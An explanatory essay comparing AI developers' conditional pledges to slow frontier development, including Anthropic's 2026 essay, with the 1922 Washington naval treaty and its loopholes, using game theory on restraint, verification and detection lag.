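# Conditional restraint pledges among AI developers and the record of the interwar naval treaties

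## What a conditional restraint pledge is

A conditional restraint pledge is a promise to refrain from something one could do if named others refrain too. The fullest record of such pledges about a leading military technology comes from the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922 in which they agreed to abandon their battleship programmes and, with a few listed exceptions, to start no new battleships for ten years.

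In June 2026, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, made a much looser pledge of the same form. It said that if systems existed for checking what other companies were doing, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, would expect to slow or temporarily pause its work "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so".

The treaty is a much stronger commitment than Anthropic's essay. The five governments signed and ratified twenty-four articles, with lists of ships by name, while Anthropic published a forecast of its own conduct. A contributor to the law and security site Lawfare took the essay to mean that the company is prepared to halt its most lucrative products if competitors verifiably do the same, but the essay uses the verb "expect", which is a weaker commitment. Legal form may matter less than this difference suggests. *Arms Control for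 Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, reviews more than a century of arms agreements and concludes that legal status had little to do with success, and that states complied mostly because they feared others would answer a violation in kind. All of those cases concern states, however, and companies must also consider antitrust law.

### The five parts of a pledge

Whether it takes the form of a treaty or of a blog post, a pledge of this kind has five parts:

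1. What the parties limit, and in what unit they count it.
2. What triggers a change, that is, which event starts, loosens or ends the restraint.
3. What response the pledge then allows, from calling a meeting to building without limit.
4. How the parties know the facts, both about the trigger and about each other's compliance.
5. How a party leaves.

The 1922 naval treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), covered all five. It limited large warships by weight. Its triggers were war and a change in a power's security, and the responses were suspension for the first and a conference for the second. Each power reported its own new ships, with no inspectors. Any party could end the treaty on two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Later naval treaties added a sharper response, the escalator clause, which let a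 party exceed a limit, after notice, when another power's shipbuilding threatened it.

Anthropic's sentence covers much less. It makes the slowdown conditional on others slowing down too, and requires that it be verifiable. It does not specify what would slow, by how much or for how long, and it identifies the other parties only as those "at or near the frontier". Favaro and Clark recognized this, writing that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

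The trigger for a pledge can be a fact about the technology rather than a rival's misconduct. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a legal analysis, describes a scheme in which several AI companies each sign an agreement with the same outside auditor, who tests their models for dangerous capabilities. Each company promises to pause certain work if one of its own models fails or if the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. The paper warns that this cross-commitment may work like a coordinated restraint on output, which creates an antitrust difficulty.

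### Tons and compute

An arms limit has to specify what it counts. In 1922 the main measure of a navy was its battleships, which were big, heavily armoured ships carrying the largest guns afloat. Battlecruisers carried guns of similar size but were usually faster and less armoured. Both types were capital ships. For new construction, the 1922 treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. The treaty did not limit the number of auxiliary vessels, the warships below those thresholds. These were cruisers, which scouted and guarded trade routes; destroyers, which were smaller, faster and armed with torpedoes; and submarines.

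Navies counted tons because everything that makes a warship dangerous or hard to sink adds weight. A designer with a fixed tonnage who wants thicker armour has to give up speed or guns. Governments could also add up the tonnage of unlike ships to measure a whole fleet. A ship's weight is called its displacement because a floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so a rival could estimate it roughly from the hull's length, beam and draught.

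A navy that had to cross an ocean needed far more fuel than one that stayed in the Mediterranean, so a limit on full weight would have put the Americans at a disadvantage to the Italians. The negotiators settled on standard displacement, the weight of a ship manned, armed and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, notes that no ship was ever in that condition but calls the measure a useful compromise. The powers could then set a quantitative limit on the total tonnage of a class of ship and a qualitative limit on the size and guns of each ship, such as 35,000 tons for a new battleship.

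The AI equivalents are less settled. A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that adjusts those numbers using data until the program performs well. When Lamberth and Scharre wrote, in the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest runs already used thousands of specialised chips for weeks at a time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips.

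Compute, like tonnage, is a physical input that can be counted and used as a proxy for the strength people worry about, but it is a less reliable one. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a developer could stay within a fixed compute limit and still do about two and a half times as much performance-equivalent training after one year. Lamberth and Scharre also point out that using a finished model takes much less compute than training it, so training is the natural stage to control. After that, unlike with a battleship, someone can copy or leak the model.

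### When restraint pays

The table shows why two parties would need a pledge even if both would be better off holding back. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain or to race. The figures are the payoffs to the party whose choice is on the left; its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles exchanged.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
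| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

The two games differ only in the reward for racing alone. Joint restraint gives a reward of 4 in both. A lone racer gets 3 in the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint yields 4p on average in both games. In the assurance game, racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint does at least as well only when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A party that sees a 50% chance of its rival restraining therefore ought to race (2.5 against 2), although joint restraint is the outcome it most prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That exceeds 4p by 2 − p, which is at least 1 because p cannot exceed 1. In a single round, racing is therefore better even for a party certain that its rival will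 restrain.

A conditional pledge can solve the assurance game because the players lack only confidence in each other. Suppose one side declares that it will restrain if the other does, and the other believes it. The listener's estimate of p rises above 2/3, so it restrains. The speaker then gets 4 if it keeps its word and 3 if it doesn't, so it does better by keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the difficulty disappears if one side can move first and in plain view.

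In the prisoner's dilemma the same declaration fails, because once the listener has restrained, the speaker gets 4 by restraining and 5 by racing, and so races. The listener can foresee this and races from the start. Moving in turn does not help, because whoever moves second still prefers 5 to 4.

Even in the assurance game, the easier case, a pledge may tell a rival nothing. A party that has privately decided to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if it does not, so it would make the pledge too, to encourage restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a statement conveys no information about what the speaker will do. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of statements that are non-binding and have no direct effect on payoffs, argues that talk keeps some meaning when the incentive to lie is limited but loses it when that incentive is too strong. Farrell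 and Rabin saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would work anyway.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this with 162 people, nearly all students, in Barcelona. In each round, one player in a pair sent a written note stating an intended move, and then both chose. Across three assurance games, one of them with the same 2/3 threshold as the table above, pairs reached joint cooperation 86% of the time, against 19% when nobody could send a note. In a prisoner's dilemma, 80% of the notes promised cooperation and 90% of the choices were defections. These results are about as close to the theory as experimental results get, though the stakes were around ten dollars per person, and a similar experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, with messages in both directions, found a much weaker effect. When Charness had senders choose their move before writing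 the note, a promise to cooperate led to joint cooperation only 46% of the time. A company that announces its readiness to slow down after settling its training schedule is in much the same position as those senders.

Promises alone don't make restraint sensible in a prisoner's dilemma, but repeating the game can. Suppose that after every round there is a probability d of another, and that both sides race for good once either has been caught racing. With the table's figures, restraint yields 4 in every round, while a breach yields 5 once and 2 from then on, so restraint holds if d is at least 1/3. This assumes that the other side notices a breach at once. If a breach stays hidden for k rounds, the breaker gets 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/3. With a delay of four rounds, d has to be at least 0.76. The delay between a breach and its discovery is called the detection lag,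 and it is why the fourth part of a pledge, how the parties know the facts, matters so much. Repetition also doesn't help if the players know which round is the last, because they will race in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

Another way is to reduce the harm of being the only one who holds back. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind arms competition. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he argued that a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. If lone restraint is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold in the assurance game falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing still has the higher payoff, now by exactly 1. Jervis also warned that leaders who sincerely prefer joint restraint cannot bind their successors to it, which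 bears on exit.

Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, but this classification is not evidence about actual payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. If governments expect relatively little harm from that catastrophe and the two states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. If they expect more harm, the game becomes one of trust, in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. If they expect very great harm, each state pauses whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues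 judge that the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing. The model's weakness is that its results depend on how much governments fear losing control of such a system, which nobody can measure well.

In 2026, "pacing" became the usual word for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, but when the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

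In between, pacing together and racing together are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. For one set of values in this range, two evenly matched firms each get 0.40 from pacing together and about 0.34 from racing together, in units of their starting profit. But a firm with a small lead does slightly worse by slowing down while its rival keeps racing than by racing from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448), so it races. The model assumes that firms care only about lost profit; if they also minded the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because in a variant where each firm's newest models stay hidden from its rival until release, a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Over much of the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is below a certain limit.

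## The Washington treaty of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan each had a capital ship programme that it could barely afford or would struggle to finish. The American programme dated from 1916 and called for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By late 1921 one was complete and the other fifteen were under construction. The Japanese navy wanted an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. According to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), all sixteen were to be less than eight years old, which would have meant finishing about two a year indefinitely. Britain had spent money on four ships of some 43,000 tons each but had not yet laid them down.

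### Why three navies were willing to stop

Japan was in a postwar recession. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and architect of the eight-eight plan, told a parliamentary budget committee in February 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" a contest with the United States. Sadao Asada, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), writes that Kato expected a continued race to ruin the country financially and wanted a chance to end it. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, an American commentary, suggested that limits might also keep Japan from going to war early to justify the money it had spent.

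Britain was also short of money. Erik Goldstein's chapter in the same volume describes labour unrest at home, revolts in Ireland and India, and an economy weakened by four years of war, all of which made extra naval spending unlikely.

The United States had the industry to outbuild both, and President Harding meant to use that as a threat. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes him telling his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, that they would talk patiently at first, but if the other powers refused, "it's a race!" He wanted a proposal drastic enough that Congress would pay for that race if the Europeans refused. It isn't clear that Congress would have paid. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), thinks the isolationist mood of the time ruled out a vigorous build-up. Kato seems to have based his view of the Americans on their industrial capacity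 rather than their politics.

The alliance between Britain and Japan was also at issue, since it was twenty years old and due for renewal. While it lasted, American planners had to consider fighting both navies at once. The conference therefore covered Pacific politics as well as ships, as Britain had proposed. On 13 December 1921 Britain, Japan, the United States and France signed a separate Four-Power Treaty. They promised to respect each other's Pacific islands and to confer over disputes, and Article IV ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance when the treaty took effect. *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924) prints the Four-Power Treaty alongside the naval one.

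### The offer of 12 November 1921

Hughes opened the conference with a plan that listed ships by name. He proposed that all three powers abandon their capital ship programmes, scrap some older ships, and lay down no new capital ships for at least ten years. His proposal, which the US Senate printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), gives the tonnage each navy would lose. The last column below shows Krepon's figures for what the three powers finally gave up.

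| | Ships, in Hughes's offer | Tons, in Hughes's offer | Tons, in the final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 23 | 583,375 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 415,000 |

Newspapers counted sixty-six ships rather than seventy, because Britain had not yet started its four new ones. Japan would also drop eight ships that it had planned but not started. The Americans offered to scrap the most tonnage, nearly three quarters of it in unfinished ships on which they had already spent over $330 million. About 70% of the tonnage Britain offered was in older ships.

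Hughes based the ratio on each fleet's existing strength, counting unfinished ships by how far construction had advanced. The American navy's planners had started from strategic needs, and their draft would have enlarged the fleet. Hughes defended his approach to the Japanese in a November 1921 telegram (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*), arguing that any ratio resting on "general assumptions of national needs" would lead straight back to competitive building. He added that existing strength would put the ratio between America and Japan closer to 10:5 than 10:6, so 10:6 was already generous.

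### Sixty percent or seventy

The Japanese navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its doctrine held that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as the Japanese if Japan had 70%, and 1.67 times as large if it had 60%. Japanese intelligence reports indicated that American planners used the same margin. No ratio could therefore satisfy both navies. If Japan had less than two thirds of the American strength, its admirals expected to lose a defensive war, and if it had more, the American admirals could not expect to win an offensive one.

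Hughes also had secret knowledge of the Japanese position. Shortly before the conference, a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, which the State Department and the army funded jointly, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code. The U.S. Army credits Yardley's staff with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. *Yardley and Yap*, a short history by the U.S. National Security Agency, reports that the messages showed Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were demanding. Their effect on the result is hard to judge, because Hughes was already calling 10:6 "essential" in his November telegram, and Asada finds that Kato decided to accept the American plan almost as soon as he heard it. The decoded messages probably made it easier for Hughes to wait, since he didn't have to guess whether a refusal was a bluff.

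Kato still needed a concession to justify the ratio at home. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes of Kato's talks with Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, in early December 1921. Kato said that he believed Japan was entitled to 70% and asked the others how he could justify 60% to his people. News of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan, he said, so it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some other islands as they were.

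Hughes first suggested a conditional arrangement in which either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, and the other could then terminate the whole naval agreement. He presented this as a personal idea, reasoning that Americans would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own territory. The powers instead chose a flat prohibition, which Hughes would accept only as part of a package with the American tonnage plan and the Four-Power Treaty.

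Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific territories, not to expand the repair facilities there and to leave the coast defences as they were. For the United States, the freeze covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians but not Hawaii. Britain accepted it for Hong Kong and for its islands east of 110 degrees east, except those near Canada and those of Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain remained free to build there. Japan accepted it for Formosa, the Pescadores, the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima and the Loochoo islands, which include Okinawa.

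A fleet without repair docks in the western Pacific would have to send damaged ships back thousands of miles, and would be weaker on arrival than its tonnage suggested. The freeze therefore gave Japan much of the security it had sought through the higher ratio. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Krepon quotes, concluded that the treaty left Japan unlikely to invade the eastern Pacific successfully and made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult. The Americans may have given up less than it seemed. An American general at the 1936 meeting called the Philippines indefensible, and an admiral noted that the United States had held them for 38 years without fortifying them.

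The other obstacle was the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had put on the scrapping list. Kato objected that it had already steamed 500 miles under its own power and had just entered service. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu*. The treaty's tables separate ships from before and after the 1916 Battle of Jutland. Keeping the *Mutsu* gave Japan two post-Jutland ships, while Britain and the United States had one each. The Americans therefore completed two more ships and Britain built two new ones, and both scrapped older battleships in exchange. This gave the United States and Britain three post-Jutland ships each to Japan's two, and it is why the final treaty let the Americans and the Japanese keep somewhat more tonnage than Hughes had proposed.

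### The limits

The final treaty listed the ships that each of the five powers could keep and set separate tonnage limits for replacement capital ships and aircraft carriers.

| | Capital ships kept at first | Capital ship ceiling, tons | Aircraft carrier ceiling, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
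| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Historians usually give the capital ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The figure of 1.75 for France and Italy fits the 500,000-ton ceiling that Hughes first proposed for the two largest navies, but with the treaty's ceiling of 525,000 tons it is 1.67. In ships of the maximum size, the treaty's ceilings allowed fifteen each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

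No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. The powers could not lay down new capital ships until 12 November 1931, except for the two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements. After that they could replace ships that were at least twenty years old, on a timetable that ran to 1942. In the meantime they could add up to 3,000 tons to an old ship, but only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons and could use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap.

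The scrapping lists also named ships. The American list has twenty-eight, thirteen of them unfinished, and the British one includes the *Dreadnought*, the ship of 1906 that had made earlier battleships obsolete. The treaty came into force on 17 August 1923. Within six months of that date, each navy had to make its listed ships unfit for war by removing the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either the side armour or the engines. Within eighteen months, it had to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets, so a government that later changed its mind would have to build new ships.

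Hughes had also proposed ceilings for auxiliary vessels, including 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines for the United States. The powers left these ceilings out of the treaty, and a race to build cruisers followed.

### What a worried government could do

Three articles near the end of the treaty set out what a power could do if circumstances changed (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

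Article XXI allowed a power to call a conference if its naval security was, "in the opinion of that Power, materially affected by any change of circumstances". This condition was very easy to meet, because the power judged its own case and the change did not have to be a breach of the treaty or even the act of another signatory. A new weapon or a fleet built by an outside country would have been enough. But the remedy was weak. The parties had to meet, but they could amend the treaty only "by mutual agreement", so any of them could block a change. The power that felt threatened remained bound by the treaty's limits in the meantime.

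The same article required the United States to arrange a conference on technical developments as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. The eight years ended in August 1931, three months before the halt in building ended.

Under Article XXII, a power fighting a war that it thought affected its naval security could notify the others and suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. It still could not turn a ship on the scrapping list back into a warship, or take over warships that its yards were building for other countries. The remaining powers then had to consult about temporary changes, and if they failed to agree, any of them could suspend its obligations too, so one country's war could release all five. A government that expected a war but was not yet fighting one could only turn to the conference under Article XXI, a gap that the escalator clauses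 of the later treaties filled.

Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last until 31 December 1936 and then continue until two years after a power gave notice. To end it at the earliest date, a power had to give notice by the end of 1934, as Japan did. Notice from one power ended the treaty for all five, so no power could leave while the others stayed bound. All five had to meet within a year of the notice.

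The treaty's timetable allowed three years to build a battleship, so the two years of warning gave rivals about five years to respond before a new ship was ready. If a government gave notice at the end of 1934 and laid down a ship on the first day it legally could, the ship would be ready at about the end of 1939. The treaty's term was also open-ended, so nobody knew in 1922 which year would be the last. This avoided the problem that cooperation unravels backwards from a known final round, but the problem returned once a power gave notice.

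### Reports without inspection

None of the twenty-four articles provided for inspection or for a penalty if a power broke the rules. A government that suspected cheating could call a conference or give notice to end the treaty, as any other power could. Each power did have to report which ships it was replacing, when it authorised, laid down and finished the new ones, and each new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught. Hughes's draft had required only the displacement. The dimensions made the report easier to check, since a rival could compare them with the ship itself.

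This was tolerable because a capital ship was very hard to hide. Building one took about three years on an open slipway, and the finished ship had to go to sea. Only seventy capital ships were on the lists, and naval officers knew them by name. A secret extra battleship would also have been useless until it was complete, and by then the other powers would probably have noticed it and started their own. In repeated-game terms, the detection lag was shorter than the time a cheat needed to benefit.

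Governments could be fairly sure how many battleships their rivals had, but much less sure what each one weighed. A 35,000-ton ship that was secretly 10% too heavy would displace an extra 3,500 tons of seawater, or 122,500 cubic feet at 35 cubic feet per ton. If its hull were 700 feet long and 105 feet wide, and filled about 70% of that rectangle at the waterline, the ship would sit less than two and a half feet deeper. Loading fuel, which standard displacement leaves out, could change its depth by as much. Hughes's draft had also banned making parts such as guns and engines before a ship was officially authorised, but the final text dropped this rule, which would have been difficult to enforce without visiting factories.

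Harold and Margaret Sprout, who wrote the first serious history of the conference in 1940, thought its lessons included the need to police compliance and to rely as little as possible on good will, as Ernest May recalls in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer. The treaty's limits on capital ship numbers depended less on good will than this suggests, because other countries could see the ships.

### The officers who objected

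Professional naval officers in all five countries disliked the treaty. Many thought a navy's size should depend on the threats it faced, which a fixed number could not reflect. They had little chance to resist, because the diplomats had kept them as technical advisers and Hughes's offer was so popular. France also objected to the ratio, declaring when it ratified the treaty that the figures did not reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

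The strongest opposition came from Japan. In July 1921 a navy committee on arms limitation had resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" at least 70%, but Kato Tomosaburo had ignored the resolution. Prime Minister Hara Kei had chosen him to lead the delegation because he thought no civilian could restrain the navy. At Washington, Kato Tomosaburo's main opponent was his own chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji (no relation).

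Kato Kanji argued that the United States, with its enormous industry, could build a fleet quickly once a war had begun, while Japan would have to fight with what it already had. Japan therefore needed relatively more ships in peacetime to be equally secure. Kato Tomosaburo drew the opposite conclusion from the same industrial gap. He thought that if Japan could not win a building race, it was safer with a limit on both sides, and that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence. His argument was the better one as long as the United States would really have built the ships. Kato Kanji also believed that a sovereign state was entitled to parity, so he regarded even 70% as a concession and the American plan as an unequal treaty.

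Kato Kanji tried to go around his chief, Kato Tomosaburo, by having a telegraph officer send his dissent directly to the Naval General Staff in Tokyo. Kato Tomosaburo had already used a separate channel to win the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo, the hero of the war with Russia. On the day Japan accepted the 60% ratio, witnesses saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now".

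Kato Kanji lost the argument in Washington, but in May 1922 he became vice-chief of the Naval General Staff. In February 1923 the government approved a new national defence policy that named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and described a clash as inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo, by then prime minister and seriously ill, consented reluctantly. He died that August, the month the treaty came into force.

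## Definitions and loopholes, 1922 to 1930

The Washington treaty let each navy build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches.

Governments competed in whatever the treaty left unrestricted. Much of what they did was lawful, even where it defeated the treaty's purpose. Rivals could object to a loophole, but they could close it only by agreeing on new wording. A breach of the treaty's terms gave them a grievance and a reason to stop complying themselves. Some cases were ambiguous, and the treaty provided no court to settle them, so each government decided for itself what the wording meant.

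### The cruiser race

According to Naval Gazing, the negotiators based the 10,000-ton ceiling on Britain's Hawkins class, cruisers of about 9,800 tons with 7.5-inch guns that the Royal Navy had designed during the war to hunt German raiders. Most British cruisers were much lighter and had 6-inch guns.

Once battleship building had stopped, the largest permitted cruiser became the nearest thing to a capital ship that a navy could build without a quota. A 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns would normally beat a smaller one with 6-inch guns, so the maximum became the standard size. Before the conference, American officers had favoured an even larger cruiser of 12,000 tons. The first two American treaty cruisers, *Pensacola* and *Salt Lake City*, displaced 9,100 tons, carried ten 8-inch guns and could reach 32 knots, and had thin armour as a result.

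Japan started a large programme of smaller warships in 1922. In December 1924 the US Congress authorised eight 10,000-ton cruisers, and Britain's Parliament hurried to approve its own programme. By 1 January 1927 Britain had begun or paid for twelve new cruisers, Japan six, the United States five, France three and Italy two. Nearly all were at the treaty limit of 10,000 tons, and each cost more than $10 million. Building to the limit was lawful, but some cruisers of these years secretly exceeded it, in breach of the treaty.

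Submarines followed the same pattern. The powers failed to agree on a special limit for them in 1922, so only the general ceiling applied. France built the *Surcouf*, a 2,880-ton submarine with 8-inch guns, the largest calibre allowed on any new warship other than a capital ship.

### Geneva, 1927

In February 1927 President Coolidge invited the other four powers to a conference in Geneva to extend the limits to smaller warships. France and Italy declined. Britain, Japan and the United States met from 20 June to 4 August but reached no binding agreement, because the British and Americans could not settle how to count cruisers.

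The American navy wanted a small number of large cruisers. The freeze on Pacific bases had helped settle the battleship ratio, but it made agreement on cruisers harder because American ships needed room for a great deal of fuel. Britain had bases all over the world and trade routes to guard between them, so it cared more about how many cruisers it had than how strong each one was. Ramold (2022), in *London Naval Treaty*, adds that the Americans used cruisers mainly as scouts and escorts for the battle fleet, while the British used them to police an empire.

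The British asked for 70 cruisers, 15 of them of 10,000 tons and the rest smaller. The Americans proposed a total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each navy to divide as it liked. At 300,000 tons the United States could have had 30 cruisers of 10,000 tons, but 70 British cruisers would have had to average less than 4,300 tons.

The American plan seemed to let each navy build what suited it, but the British argued that one navy's choices affected the other's. If the United States built thirty cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain would have to build more of that type, using up tonnage it needed for small cruisers. The British wanted separate totals for heavy and light cruisers. The Americans objected that this would leave them with an allowance they could fill only with ships they had no use for. Late in the talks, the Americans offered to accept 400,000 tons each if 250,000 of it could be in 10,000-ton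 ships. Japan suggested a cap of twelve heavy cruisers each for the two larger navies and eight for itself, but neither of the larger navies was ready to accept it.

Ramsay MacDonald, who became Britain's prime minister in 1929, blamed the naval officers in the delegations for thinking about war when they should have been making peace. The officers certainly had more influence than Hughes had allowed his admirals in 1921. But the British and American navies had different jobs, and civilian negotiators could not have changed that. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, places the low point in relations between the two countries just after Geneva. In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers, which brought the American total, built or planned, to twenty-three.

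### What counted as a ton

Standard displacement excluded fuel and reserve boiler water, so a designer short of tonnage could either lighten the ship or move some of its weight into an excluded category.

The US Navy took care in applying the first method to the carrier *Ranger*. MacDonald's *Carriers from the Keel*, a history from a navy magazine, describes many letters between two bureaus about the hangar paint. The bureaus tested white, light grey and aluminium, and aluminium was the lightest and most reflective. The finished ship was still 700 tons over its design.

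The evidence for the second method is thinner. In the comments on Naval Gazing, the blog's author and a reader mention, without references, an American cruiser class in which the navy relabelled half of the ammunition storage as "emergency reserves", turrets balanced with reserve boiler water (which did not count) instead of lead (which did), and anti-torpedo compartments that crews kept dry so that the liquid would not add to the total. All of these fit the wording of the definition, which covered items "intended to be carried in war", because a government could always argue about what it intended. The official totals were also less uniform than they seemed, because ships already complete in 1922 kept the tonnage calculated by their own country's method.

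The largest American claim of this kind concerned the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Article IX made an exception for two carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American naval delegates had asked for it to save two unfinished battlecruisers of more than 43,000 tons, though Hughes would rather have sunk them. The designers then found they could not build an effective carrier within 33,000 tons.

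The American government applied another clause, the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting old ships against aircraft and submarines, to the two conversions. Naval Gazing reports that the navy listed them at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk" for nearly their whole careers, though they actually displaced 36,000.

The case against this reading seems stronger than the case for it. The clause did name aircraft carriers, but it concerned the reconstruction of "retained" ships and referred to "existing tonnage". These two ships were still under construction as carriers, and Article IX had set a specific maximum for such conversions. Even so, an asterisk in the official list is very different from a false report, because a rival who sees it knows there is something to ask about.

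The asterisk gave the navy an extra 6,000 tons of quota. The navy counted the pair as 66,000 tons, which left 69,000 of its 135,000. At their true weight, it would have had 63,000 left. In 1927 the General Board, the navy's senior planning body, proposed using all 69,000 tons to build one 13,800-ton carrier a year for five years. Congress paid for only one, the *Ranger*. By the time it was launched, the Board had decided that a carrier needed at least 20,000 tons to be effective.

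Governments sometimes chose not to act on a reading of the treaty they thought correct. The clause that allowed the extra 3,000 tons also banned changes to the "general type of mounting" of a battleship's main guns. In March 1923 Congress voted $6.5 million to alter thirteen older battleships so that their guns could be raised higher and fire farther, after the Navy Secretary told it that Britain had already done the same. The British ambassador denied this the next day, and Britain later argued that the work would be forbidden reconstruction. Hughes thought the change lawful but warned that it would "tend to evoke the competition" that his government was trying to reduce. The navy put the work off, and in the summer of 1927 the guns still could not rise above 15 degrees. Naval Gazing reverses the two positions, with the Americans first regarding the change as banned, but the British protests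 of 1923 and 1924 do not fit that account.

### The carrier that did not count

The Japanese carrier *Ryujo* shows how a loophole opened and closed. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed solely to carry aircraft, so a smaller ship built for the same purpose was not legally a carrier. It was also too small and too lightly armed to be a capital ship, so it was grouped with cruisers and destroyers. The negotiators may not have thought the gap worth closing, since American officers considered 20,000 to 25,000 tons the best size for a carrier.

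Japan was using much of its carrier quota for two large conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Its 1927 building programme added the *Ryujo*, a design of about 8,000 tons that would not count toward the quota. At Geneva that summer, the Japanese delegation proposed that carriers under 10,000 tons remain unrestricted, which would have formalized an unintended exemption.

According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the original design held 24 aircraft, which the Japanese navy decided were too few to be effective. The navy added a second hangar on top of the first without enlarging the hull, raising the capacity to 48 aircraft, 37 of them operational. Old Tokyo, a history site, dates this change to between the start of construction in 1929 and the launch in 1931. The *Ryujo* was top-heavy and too lightly built. After about a year in service it went back to the shipyard, where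 workers removed two of its main guns, fitted larger bulges along the hull and, according to Navypedia, a ship reference site, laid 1,200 tons of lead as ballast.

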